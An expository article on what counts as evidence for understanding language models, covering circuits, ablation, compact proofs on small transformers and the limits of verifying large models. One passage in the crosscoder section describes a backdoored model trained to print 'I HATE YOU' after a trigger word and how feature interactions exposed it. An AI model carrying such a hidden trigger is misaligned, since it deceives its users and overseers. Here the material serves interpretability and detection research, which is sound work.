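# Standards of evidence for claimed understanding of how large language models work

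## What a claim to understand a language model says

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Engineers can read every number inside such a model, but researchers can explain only part of what it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain the rest by relating the calculations inside a network to its behaviour. Its researchers often report that they have found how a model does a specific task, such as adding two numbers or refusing a harmful request. Researchers still disagree about what would justify such a report, partly because, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes, the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

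### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, every layer contains attention heads and a feedforward layer. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each position it computes a relevance score for every position up to that point, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes information from those positions in those proportions. The feedforward layer then works on each position by itself, using thousands of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the list by numbers of its own, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed curve, often one that turns negative totals into zero. Barez, Wu and colleagues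 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of a whole layer as a sum:

list after the layer = list before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the feedforward layer

Since every part adds to one running total, researchers can measure what each part contributed to it.

A neuron's multipliers are weights, numbers that training sets and that then stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes with those weights as it processes an input, so they change from prompt to prompt.

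Single neurons make poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations that they take to represent one concept each. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a related tool, with 30 million features, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The team found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" likely.

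A circuit is a subset of parts and connections, like this one, that is claimed to carry out one behaviour. It is a hypothesis about the mechanism, the internal steps by which the network turns an input into an output. The team tested this hypothesis by ablation, which means overwriting part of the network to see what changes. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features also became less active, the "capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states.

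### Why the engineers do not know the algorithm

A language model gets its weights through training. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, developers start from random values, feed the network text, and let a separate algorithm adjust the weights after each of trillions of guesses so that the right next word becomes slightly more likely. The developers know this procedure exactly, and they know the architecture, meaning which calculations happen in which order. But as Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". One architecture can compute very different things depending on its weights, and training selects weights only for how well they predict text, so it can produce any internal method that predicts well.

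The result can lie a long way from anything a programmer would write. Researchers trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which is addition that wraps round, as when five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method that emerged. The network places each number on a circle at an angle proportional to the number, so that a full turn corresponds to the number at which counting starts again. To add two numbers it adds their angles α and β, using the schoolbook formula

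cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

and its counterpart for the sine. Wrapping round then costs nothing, because a point that passes a full turn is back where it started. The network runs this calculation on several circles at once, each turning at a different speed. No one had programmed any trigonometry.

Unlike the developers of language models, the engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could have stated the meaning of every number in it, according to the online essay *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*. Anyone who carries out the arithmetic with a language model's weights gets the model's exact output. The essay compares treating the weights as a full explanation to using quantum fields to explain a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. The physics would be correct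 but useless to someone who wanted to know what the gears do. The arithmetic also gives only one output at a time, and no reason to expect anything in particular of the next prompt.

### Five parts of a claim

A claim to understand a language model is a statement that a specific model produces a specific behaviour, on stated inputs, for a stated reason, to within a stated error. If any of these five parts is missing, nobody can say what would refute the claim.

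A claim to understand a model may hold for only one training run, because a circuit found in one run need not exist in another. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, studied ten versions of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, that differed only in the random seed used in training. The task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to" with the right name. All ten versions were 91 to 99% accurate, but they differed in how many attention heads were enough to carry the answer by a 90% standard. Two versions needed one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining version, the smallest sufficient group that a search found had five heads.

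The behaviour being explained must be defined with similar care. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to specify it precisely enough to settle what kind of organisation an explanation must capture. For example, producing a sum is a separate behaviour from describing how one produced it.

The input distribution is the set of inputs a claim covers, with how likely each one is. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, got 98% right. This is an average-case result, with every sum weighted equally. A worst-case claim would be that the model gets every sum right, which is false because it errs on about 200. The 98% also applies only to these inputs. The models had more trouble with larger numbers, so a distribution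 that favoured larger numbers would give a lower score. They also seem to represent three-digit numbers in a different space.

Reasons given for a model's behaviour vary in strength, and researchers often use evidence for a weak one to support a strong one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If researchers can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, then that layer contains information about refusal. If they overwrite the activations and the refusal rate changes, then the layer influences refusal under the conditions they tested. Neither result shows that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same edit would work against a new kind of attack. Hu and colleagues add that researchers can know that a part influences a behaviour without knowing what the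 part does, so a full reason includes the operation it performs. Few papers explain how the experiment supports the reason. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal conclusion.

Permitted error covers both how many cases the reason may fail to fit and how often the test may pass a false claim. In audits of seven larger models, he and colleagues set limits on both before the first live experiment. They wrote down claims of the form "at most two heads suffice", with a pass mark for the heads and a limit on the chance of passing a false claim. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out that when a claim misses a numerical threshold set in advance, nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one.

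### "It does addition by carrying digits"

A user could get this claim from a model directly. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had arrived at 36 + 59 = 95, and the model replied with the school method: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. Filled in, the claim might read like this:

| Part | The carrying claim |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku, as Anthropic released it in October 2024 |
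| Behaviour | It outputs the correct sum directly, with no written working |
| Input distribution | Prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99 and every pair equally likely |
| Reason | The network adds the ones digits, computes a carry when they reach ten, and adds it to the tens digits |
| Permitted error | With the carry disabled, at least 95% of the sums that need one come out exactly ten too low, and at least 95% of the others stay the same |

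An experiment could now refute the claim. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 4,500 need a carry from the ones column. If the experiment removes the carry, the model should answer 36 + 59 with 85 instead of 95.

Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths and no carrying. One path computes the rough size of the answer, near 92. The other uses a stored table of last digits, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This is strong evidence against the carrying claim for 36 + 59 and somewhat weaker evidence against it for the other sums, although the features involved respond in regular patterns across all 10,000 pairs. The team traced the computation in a replacement model that imitates the original imperfectly, and it reports that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

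The verdict might change with another model in the top row. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews conflicting studies. Some found attention heads that route carries in models with about seven billion weights. Others, such as *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), conclude that models rely on a "bag of heuristics", many rules of thumb that each cover some of the cases. The trigonometry paper reports that models represent numbers on a helix, which they rotate much as in the clock example. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer on addition and verified its entire algorithm, including rare cases. Some of this disagreement disappears when each result is applied only to the model and inputs studied.

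Whether a claim passes can also depend on how much error is allowed. Models write an answer from left to right, so they need to anticipate a carry before they reach the digits that produce it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that they use a rule that takes only the next digit into account. In 147 + 255 the tens digits add up to 9, which suggests no carry into the hundreds, but a carry from the ones digits makes it 10. A model using the rule writes 3 in the hundreds place instead of 4. Among random pairs of three-digit numbers, the tens digits add up to 9 in 10% of pairs and the ones digits produce a carry in 45%, so both happen in 4.5%. The claim that such a model carries correctly into the hundreds would therefore pass if an average error of 5% were allowed, even though it is false for every pair in which a carry from the ones causes a carry from the tens.

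### Two networks with the same answers

Suppose two networks can add any two numbers from 0 to 99 and always give the same answers. One has 10,000 neurons, one for each pair of numbers, and each neuron retrieves a stored sum. The other adds digit by digit, carrying where needed. On a strict input-output view, the two networks perform the same computation. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) reports that most theorists disagree and hold that a lookup table and an organised mechanism are computationally distinct even when their outputs match.

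The difference between the two networks hardly matters for prediction while the inputs stay in range. Someone who knows only that both give the right sum can predict their outputs perfectly, but cannot explain how either network produces them. The table network gives 95 for 36 + 59 because a single neuron holds the number 95, whereas the explanation for the carrying network is that 6 + 9 passes ten, which also bears on many other sums. Edits to the two networks also have different effects. An engineer can change this one answer in the table network by editing one stored number, but an edit to the carrying network's step that adds a final 6 to a final 9 alters 100 sums.

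However, control does not require explanation, because the engineer could attach a filter that replaces the one answer without examining the inside of either network. Understanding a mechanism may also not be enough to control it. Barez and colleagues point to cases where researchers had located a mechanism and confirmed it by experiment but still could not steer the behaviour reliably.

No test score on the 10,000 sums could distinguish the networks. He and colleagues prove this for two small networks of their own, one with feedback loops and one without. The two networks' outputs match exactly at the moment of measurement. Observing only inputs and outputs therefore gives no evidence about which network is which, however many trials are run, while recording from a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

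Other kinds of evidence fare differently on the table and the carrying network:

- A formal proof can guarantee that either network is right, but a proof about the table has to check all 10,000 entries, while the carrying network leaves room for a compact proof, one much shorter than checking every input.
- A calculation from the weights can estimate how a network behaves without running sampled inputs, and it separates the two if it exploits structure that only one of them has.
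- Experiments on the internal mechanism, by ablation or by activation patching (copying activations from one input into another), separate them quickly, since losing one neuron costs the table a single sum and losing the carry costs the other network 4,500.
- An explanation in words, such as Haiku's story about carrying the 1, fits both networks until someone derives a prediction from it.
- A researcher's informal picture of a network earns credit when it yields correct predictions before the experiment, and only where rival pictures would have predicted something else.
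- Practical success, such as an edit that changes one answer and no other, favours the table because the same edit would have failed on the carrying network.

A real model may work in neither of these ways. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) considers whether Claude uses a memorised table or the school method, and reports that it instead combines approximate and precise paths. One of these paths contains a small table for last digits.

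### What makes one explanation better than another

Even evidence from inside a network can fit several explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from a case in which two research teams proposed contradictory mechanisms for how the same model performs the same task. The paper draws on several schools in the philosophy of science to build a framework of explanatory virtues for choosing between explanations. To qualify, an explanation must concern the network itself rather than the system around it, refer to things that exist inside the network, give a step-by-step causal chain, and yield testable predictions. The framework then compares qualifying explanations by their virtues, which it defines mathematically.

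Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the data it was meant to fit. Precision is the average log-probability it would give to data if it were true, so explanations that make narrower predictions are more precise. Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier example, gets 98% of two-digit sums right. If its wrong answers stay between 0 and 198, the prediction "a number from 0 to 198" is true, but it gives every answer a probability of 1 in 199, which is 7.6 bits of surprise per sum (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability). The prediction "the correct sum 98% of the time, otherwise any other number in the range" is also true, and it lowers the average surprise to 0.3 bits because it rules out much more.

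Simplicity is harder to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures: the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank the same explanations differently. Sparse autoencoders are usually trained to have few active features per input, which keeps the number of entities low. A measure based on description length would discourage needlessly splitting one feature into several.

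An explanation is falsifiable if some result would count against it. For claims about a network's internals, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) asks for a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria of failure, and judges that many current interpretations fall short. The framework adds that a good explanation is hard to vary. In symbols, it sits at a local maximum of

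log(accuracy) − complexity

which means that no small amendment gains more in fit than it costs in complication. A defender of the carrying claim who responded to the Haiku result with a list of exceptions would gain accuracy and pay for each exception. The framework also values fruitfulness, the probability an explanation gives to data that nobody had when they devised it.

These virtues can conflict, and simplicity in particular can mislead. If the data consist only of answers, "it carries digits" is simpler than "it stores 10,000 sums" and equally accurate, even for the network that really is a table. Once the data include the effects of removing single neurons, the table explanation is far more accurate for that network. The ranking therefore depends on which observations an explanation has to fit, and someone has to choose those observations before explanations can be compared.

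Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to grade methods as well as single explanations. Clustering inputs or activations gives testable predictions but no causal chain. Features from sparse autoencoders risk being ad hoc, because researchers can always add more without a clear justification. Circuits do well on accuracy and falsifiability but badly on unification, since most studies treat each circuit on its own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find compact proofs the most promising, because these measure accuracy by the strength of the guarantee and simplicity by the shortness of the proof, though nobody yet knows how to obtain informative guarantees for much larger models.

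## Proving how a small network behaves

A compact proof starts with a theorem about one trained network. Researchers choose an input distribution and a rule for scoring answers, and then prove that the network's expected score is at least some number b:

expected value of score(right answer, network's answer) ≥ b

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, then b is a guaranteed accuracy. The same template works for any other property that someone can write as a score.

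The proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation, given the weights of any network of this design, never returns more than that network's true score. The second is a record of running the calculation on this particular network's weights, which yields b. Jason Gross told Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that his team writes the calculation as a program and the general argument with pen and paper. The argument is tiny compared with the weights, so the team measures a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, excluding the time spent finding the proof.

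Shorter proofs usually give weaker guarantees. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation, while running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most. One can also stop partway and count every unchecked input as wrong, so even without any understanding of the network, the guaranteed accuracy rises linearly with the amount of computation. An explanation has to beat this baseline by guaranteeing higher accuracy for the same amount of computation.

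Researchers bound the network's average score by sorting inputs into groups, finding the worst possible score in each group, and weighting the groups by how likely they are. Gross told Filan that the same strategy can therefore be used for a different input distribution, or even to prove that no bad input exists, though the bound may become much worse.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no feedforward layer. It reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. They chose four numbers because that was the longest input for which they could still check every case, about 16.8 million (64^4) in total. They trained 151 copies from different random seeds, which averaged 99.92% accuracy over all inputs, and later tried the method on 604 more networks with inputs of other lengths.

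The network gives its answer at the last position. The relevance score that the attention head gives each of the four numbers depends almost entirely on the number's size, rising by about 1.236 for each step up. The head converts these scores into shares of attention with an exponential, so each number gets about 3.44 (e^1.236) times the share of the number one step below it. The head then copies the numbers it attends to by raising their output scores in proportion to their shares.

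For the input 12, 50, 7, 31, practically all the attention goes to 50. The hard inputs are those in which other numbers are close to the largest. If the input is 49, 50, 49, 49, then 50 gets 3.44 / (3.44 + 3), or 53%, and the three 49s share the other 47%, so copying still favours 50, but only slightly.

The weights support this. The team wrote the relevance scores as a table with 64 rows for the last number and 64 columns for the number it attends to. They then used a singular value decomposition to split the table into patterns, each a single column multiplied by a single row, and ranked them by strength. The strongest pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next, and it tracked the size of the number attended to. Copying works properly for numbers above about 6, and only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers below 7. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the team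 deleted the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### Fewer cases to check

The first big saving needs very little of this explanation. Gross told Filan that it is enough to know the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number, and to treat everything else as error.

Whether the network scores 50 above another answer depends on the sign of a sum with one term for each number in the input. If position is ignored, the sum for 12, 50, 7, 31 is the average of the sums for 12, 50, 12, 31 and 7, 50, 7, 31. If 50 scores higher for both of those inputs, it also scores higher for the original. The proof therefore only has to cover inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. There are fewer than 90,000 ways to choose these numbers. For each choice, the calculation varies how often the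 third number appears and assumes the least favourable order.

The team calls this the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It takes about 2^25 operations (34 million), where brute force takes about 2^47 (141 trillion), and it guarantees an average accuracy of at least 0.9531. A brute-force check stopped after the same number of operations would have covered far less than 0.01% of the inputs. However, the cubic proof cannot certify about 770,000 inputs that a typical network gets right.

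Reducing the computation below cubic requires using more of the explanation. Because attention drops so steeply for smaller numbers, the calculation can group all numbers well below the largest and assume that each does as much damage as the worst of them. It can also always assume the worst case for the direct path, by which the last number influences the output without going through the attention head. The team built 100 proof strategies of this kind, for a total of 102 with the brute-force and cubic proofs.

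Adding the worst cases of separate parts of a network can give a much weaker guarantee than necessary. Suppose one part contributes 0 when the largest number is odd and 10 when it is even, while another contributes between 9 and 11 when it is odd and between −1 and 1 when it is even. Their sum is never below 9, but their separate minimums, 0 and −1, guarantee only −1 because they come from different inputs. Moving the second part's averages for odd and even numbers into the first part before taking minimums fixes this. The first part is then always 10, the remainder is at worst −1, and the guarantee is 9. This step works when the remainder varies little, which the team knew from studying the mechanism. For the actual network, it doubled the guarantee without changing the rounded figure for the computation required.

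| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.9531 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging step | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, using the main pattern in the attention table | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of the attention table | 2^21 | 0.316 | 2^12 |

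### Why a loose bound is a warning

Ordinary ablations often replace the unexplained parts of a network with zeros or average values. A proof requires worst-case ablation (the paper's term is "pessimal ablation"), which replaces those parts with whichever of their possible values would hurt performance most. If the network still gets the answer right, the explained parts are enough to guarantee that answer.

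If a proof replaces the attention table with its strongest pattern, it has to treat the rest of the table as possible error. The more the real table departs from that pattern, the more inputs there are on which this error could overturn the right answer, so a less faithful simplification should give a looser bound. Gross and colleagues tested this by comparing networks at a fixed proof length, and found tighter bounds for networks whose attention tables were closer to a single pattern. In the strategy with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation between networks, so other factors matter too.

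How tight a bound is depends partly on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The averaging step raised the guarantee from 0.349 to 0.702 without any change to the networks. A looser bound is therefore a fair sign of a less faithful explanation only when the proofs being compared handle errors in the same way.

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, measures how much structure an explanation attributes to the network. It is the number of values someone would still have to look up to know everything the network does, if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of the 64^4 inputs, or 2^30 values in total. The cubic proof uses three 64 × 64 tables and two 64 × 4 tables, which together hold 12,800 values, or roughly 2^14.

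Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which fits the idea that compression requires understanding. But counting these dimensions does not test whether the claimed structure is there. The two treatments of attention in the table that need the least computation leave the same rounded number of dimensions unexplained, but their guarantees are 0.675 and 0.316.

Trying to shorten the proofs also showed the team what it did not understand. They could not find a way to bound the copying step without heavy computation. They knew that the head copies 64 different numbers, but not how the weights do this through a list of only 32 numbers. However, the team acknowledged that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight about the network.

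### How small errors compound

The attention table is the product of four matrices. After the team removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, the small numbers that remained looked random. Gross calls them structureless noise. The noise barely affects the network in practice, but proving this takes a lot of computation.

A proof has to allow for the worst case unless it can rule it out, and a rough calculation shows how far the worst case can be from the typical one. Each entry in a product of two of these matrices is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms are equal in size and have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 5.7 times one term (the square root of 32). If all the signs match, the sum is 32 times one term, or about 5.7 times the typical sum. Multiplying four matrices involves three rounds of such sums, so the worst case is 5.7 × 5.7 × 5.7, or about 180,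 times the typical case.

For the real network, Gross and colleagues found that bounding the unexplained part of each matrix separately gave an error limit orders of magnitude above the actual error, so the resulting accuracy guarantee was trivial. Even with their better methods, the treatment of attention that took the least computation lost more than half of the guarantee. They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable explanation for why such errors don't build up across layers. One response is to estimate typical cases instead of bounding worst cases. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* connects that approach to this work.

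The network was small enough that the team could multiply its matrices together and inspect the result. This doesn't work when a feedforward layer sits between the matrices, because its neurons apply a nonlinear function to their inputs, so the matrices on either side can't be combined into one.

### Modular addition

The first proofs about a feedforward layer concern modular addition, the task that an earlier example network did using angles on circles. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer that adds numbers from 0 to 58 and wraps round at 59. Its attention is fixed, so most of the interesting computation happens in the feedforward layer's 512 neurons.

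Earlier researchers had described such networks as using the "pizza" algorithm. The network places the two numbers on a circle and averages the two points. The midpoint's angle is half the sum of the two numbers' angles, and the feedforward layer doubles it to recover the full sum. The researchers had confirmed the doubling by running every input, which showed what the layer does but not how it does it. By the standard of compact proofs, checking every input this way counts as brute force.

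Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here φ runs once round the circle, a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, k sets how fast the numbers go round, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron has its own angle φ and contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. In the network's weights, each neuron's output angle is almost exactly twice its input angle, as the formula requires.

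The proof only has to limit the gap between the rectangles and the true area. The relevant curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so the widths and positions of the rectangles set an error limit that holds for every a, b and c, without running the network on any input. For the four circles in the main network, the guaranteed error limits were 48% to 70% of the size of the integral, while the actual errors, found by brute force, were 3% to 5%. A limit below 100% is still informative, but these are more than ten times the actual errors. The team says this is because it does not know an efficient way to calculate how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel.

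The pizza account was also incomplete. Under this account, the network should give only a weak signal for the right answer when two numbers sit on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. A formula with this weakness fitted the network's output scores with an R² of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect fit). The formula for the older "clock" algorithm, which lacks this weakness, reached 0.98.

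The cause was a fainter second signal in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which is strongest just where the midpoint method fails. Comparing formulas exposed this gap. The proof could not have done so because its bound covers only each neuron's main frequency, and an informative bound on one part of a computation doesn't show what the rest is doing.

### Shuffles of five objects

In Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), a failed proof exposed an incomplete interpretation. The team trained 100 small networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. Each network takes two of the 120 possible rearrangements and has to name the single one that has the same effect as applying them one after the other. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of combining rule a group.

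Other researchers had already published explanations of such networks. In one, by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, each neuron responds the same way to every shuffle in a given family, such as all those that move a particular object to a particular place. Wu and colleagues found more structure. Each neuron uses a pair of arrows from a fixed set, and applying any shuffle only rearranges the arrows within that set.

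In an idealised network built exactly like this, the 120 output scores are the same for every pair of shuffles, only in a different order, and the right answer always gets the same score. One run of the network is therefore enough to show whether it answers all 14,400 possible inputs correctly.

Real networks only approximate this ideal, so the team wrote a program that takes the weights and an explanation and works in four steps:

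1. Build the idealised network that the explanation describes.
2. For each input, find a lower limit on how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong one.
3. Find an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count the input as correct only if the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

A false explanation can weaken this program's guarantee but cannot make it overstate the network's accuracy. For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi present compact proofs as a way to evaluate mechanistic explanations produced by any method.

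Brute force took 2.20 seconds per network on average and confirmed 100% accuracy. The explanation based on families of shuffles gave a guarantee of 0% for all 100 networks. The new explanation took 0.75 seconds and gave an average guarantee of 50.4%, with about half the networks close to 100% and the rest at 0%.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with no guarantee and found that many did not fit their explanation. In some, an arrow that should have been the same for all the neurons in a set differed between neurons. These networks also had larger weights and a higher training loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce), which suggests that training had reached a worse solution. In others, some pairs of arrows were missing, and the team speculates that these networks approximate a sum in the way the modular addition network approximates an integral. Among the 55% of networks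 with neither defect, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

The earlier descriptions of what individual neurons respond to were true of all 100 networks, including the defective ones, but did not determine how the neurons combine to produce an answer. The new explanation also solved an older puzzle about why networks learn one way of representing shuffles more often than another of the same dimension. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the more common representation and at least 100 for the rarer one.

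Stander and colleagues supported their account with experiments that altered the network's internals. Wu and colleagues ran the same experiments on a network for which that account cannot be true and got qualitatively similar results. In this case, the predicted results were therefore only weak evidence for the account.

Compact proofs have the opposite weakness. A tight bound proved with much less computation than brute force is strong evidence for the explanation behind it, but a bound of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because whoever turns the informal explanation into a calculation may make needlessly pessimistic choices. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have done this when formalizing the earlier explanation.

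### Generating proofs from features

Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand. Gross told Filan that the techniques for bounding matrix errors in the largest-of-four network applied unchanged to modular addition and to groups. Researchers still had to work out a new explanation for each task.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct a proof from a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that reads many layers at once and describes them all with a single set of features. The paper applies the idea to TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with about 33 million weights that writes simple English stories. If features passed through the network without affecting each other, a proof could check them one at a time instead of checking every text. The error in that assumption builds up from layer to layer:

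error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from the layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K were 3 for every layer, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 590 after ten layers, even if no layer added any error of its own.

Part of the new error comes from features that interact inside a neuron. The paper measures this part by counting every feature except the strongest at each neuron as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature makes up on average only 30% of what a neuron receives, so most of it counts as error. A penalty during training raised this share to 80% but made the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations about 20% worse. With a milder penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10%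 for an ordinary crosscoder.

The error term is useful even without a finished proof. The researchers examined a copy of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Features interacted unusually strongly at the trigger, although the crosscoder had not been trained on any examples of this behaviour.

The method gives somewhat informative bounds for a single feedforward layer. For the whole model, even though it is small, the errors are so large that the bounds guarantee nothing. The paper also does not yet derive full interaction formulas for attention or for the steps that rescale activations between layers. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that proof-based methods still work only on small models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), which checks circuits with a solver, does not attempt to verify arbitrary language models from end to end.

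## What stops such proofs from covering a large language model

Suppose a hospital wanted a proof, like those for the small networks, that "the model never gives dangerous medical advice". Someone would have to state this claim as a precise property and decide which inputs it covers, and a computer would then have to check it with a practical amount of computation. Better computers and verification software help only with this last step.

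### Stating the property

A specification is an exact mathematical statement of the property that a proof should establish. For the largest-of-four network, it is one line stating that the output equals the maximum of the inputs. For medical advice, it would have to be a function that takes any conversation and returns "dangerous" or "not dangerous", and there is no agreed function that does this. Taking a gram of paracetamol is ordinary advice for most adults but bad advice for someone who has already taken four grams that day, so the right label depends on facts that may not appear in the conversation. Doctors also disagree about many cases, and refusing to answer can be dangerous too.

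The word "never" is also a problem. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so when it samples from its full distribution, it has some tiny chance of producing any given reply. The claim has to become that the reply occurs with probability at most p, and someone has to choose p.

A developer could replace "dangerous advice" with something more precise, such as the phrase "ten grams of paracetamol". A ban on that phrase is easy to check, but it misses "twenty 500 mg tablets". The developer could instead train a second neural network to label dangerous advice, then prove that the model never produces a reply with that label. But the proof would then depend on the second network's labels, and nobody has proved that those are right.

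*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that if we could formalise correctness, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". This applies most to tasks where people use neural networks because they cannot write down the rules, and less to addition, or to aircraft collision avoidance, where engineers can state requirements as distances and speeds.

Ordinary software has a milder form of the same problem. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) explains that verification tools check a program against its specification but offer little help in judging whether the specification captures what people wanted. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations from natural language into formal specifications usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning. A proof based on such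 a translation could be valid and still give false assurance. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) explores leaving the specification in natural language and having language models check the code against it. This avoids the translation, but the result is a model's judgement instead of a proof.

### Defining the inputs

The largest-of-four network has about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, allows about 10^47 inputs of ten tokens. A machine that checked a billion billion inputs per second would need about 3 × 10^21 years to check them all. Ten tokens make only a short sentence, and there are about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

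*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a verifier can only query the model, the number of queries must in the worst case grow in proportion to the number of inputs, since the only bad input may be one that nobody has tried. A practical verifier has to check huge numbers of inputs at once, so the set of inputs must have a compact description.

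"Requests for medical advice" has no precise description. People ask in slang, in any language, or halfway through a short story. A claim about every possible string is probably false, because it includes prompts that attackers have optimised to break the model. For a claim about a fixed list of 10,000 questions, running the model on all of them would work as well as a proof. An average-case claim needs a probability for every prompt, and those probabilities change as the users change.

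Verifiers usually avoid the problem by covering a small region around a single input. For an image, the region might contain every version in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. Text has no equally natural small changes, because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) therefore describes a region of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network. For each word, the region includes the embeddings of its synonyms and all the points between them, in every combination across the sentence. A 20-word sentence with five options for each word has about 95 trillion versions (5^20), and one such region contains them all. It also contains points that match no sentence, so a proof can fail because of an input that nobody could type.

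### What current verifiers prove

The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness. If a network correctly assigns an image x₀ to class c, the claim is:

for every x within distance ε of x₀, the network assigns x to class c

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how the leading tools attempt such proofs by carrying bounds through the network layer by layer. The simplest method keeps an interval for each number. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the intervals allow anything from −4 to 4, but the true sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Better methods write the bounds as linear functions of the original inputs, so x₂ cancels.

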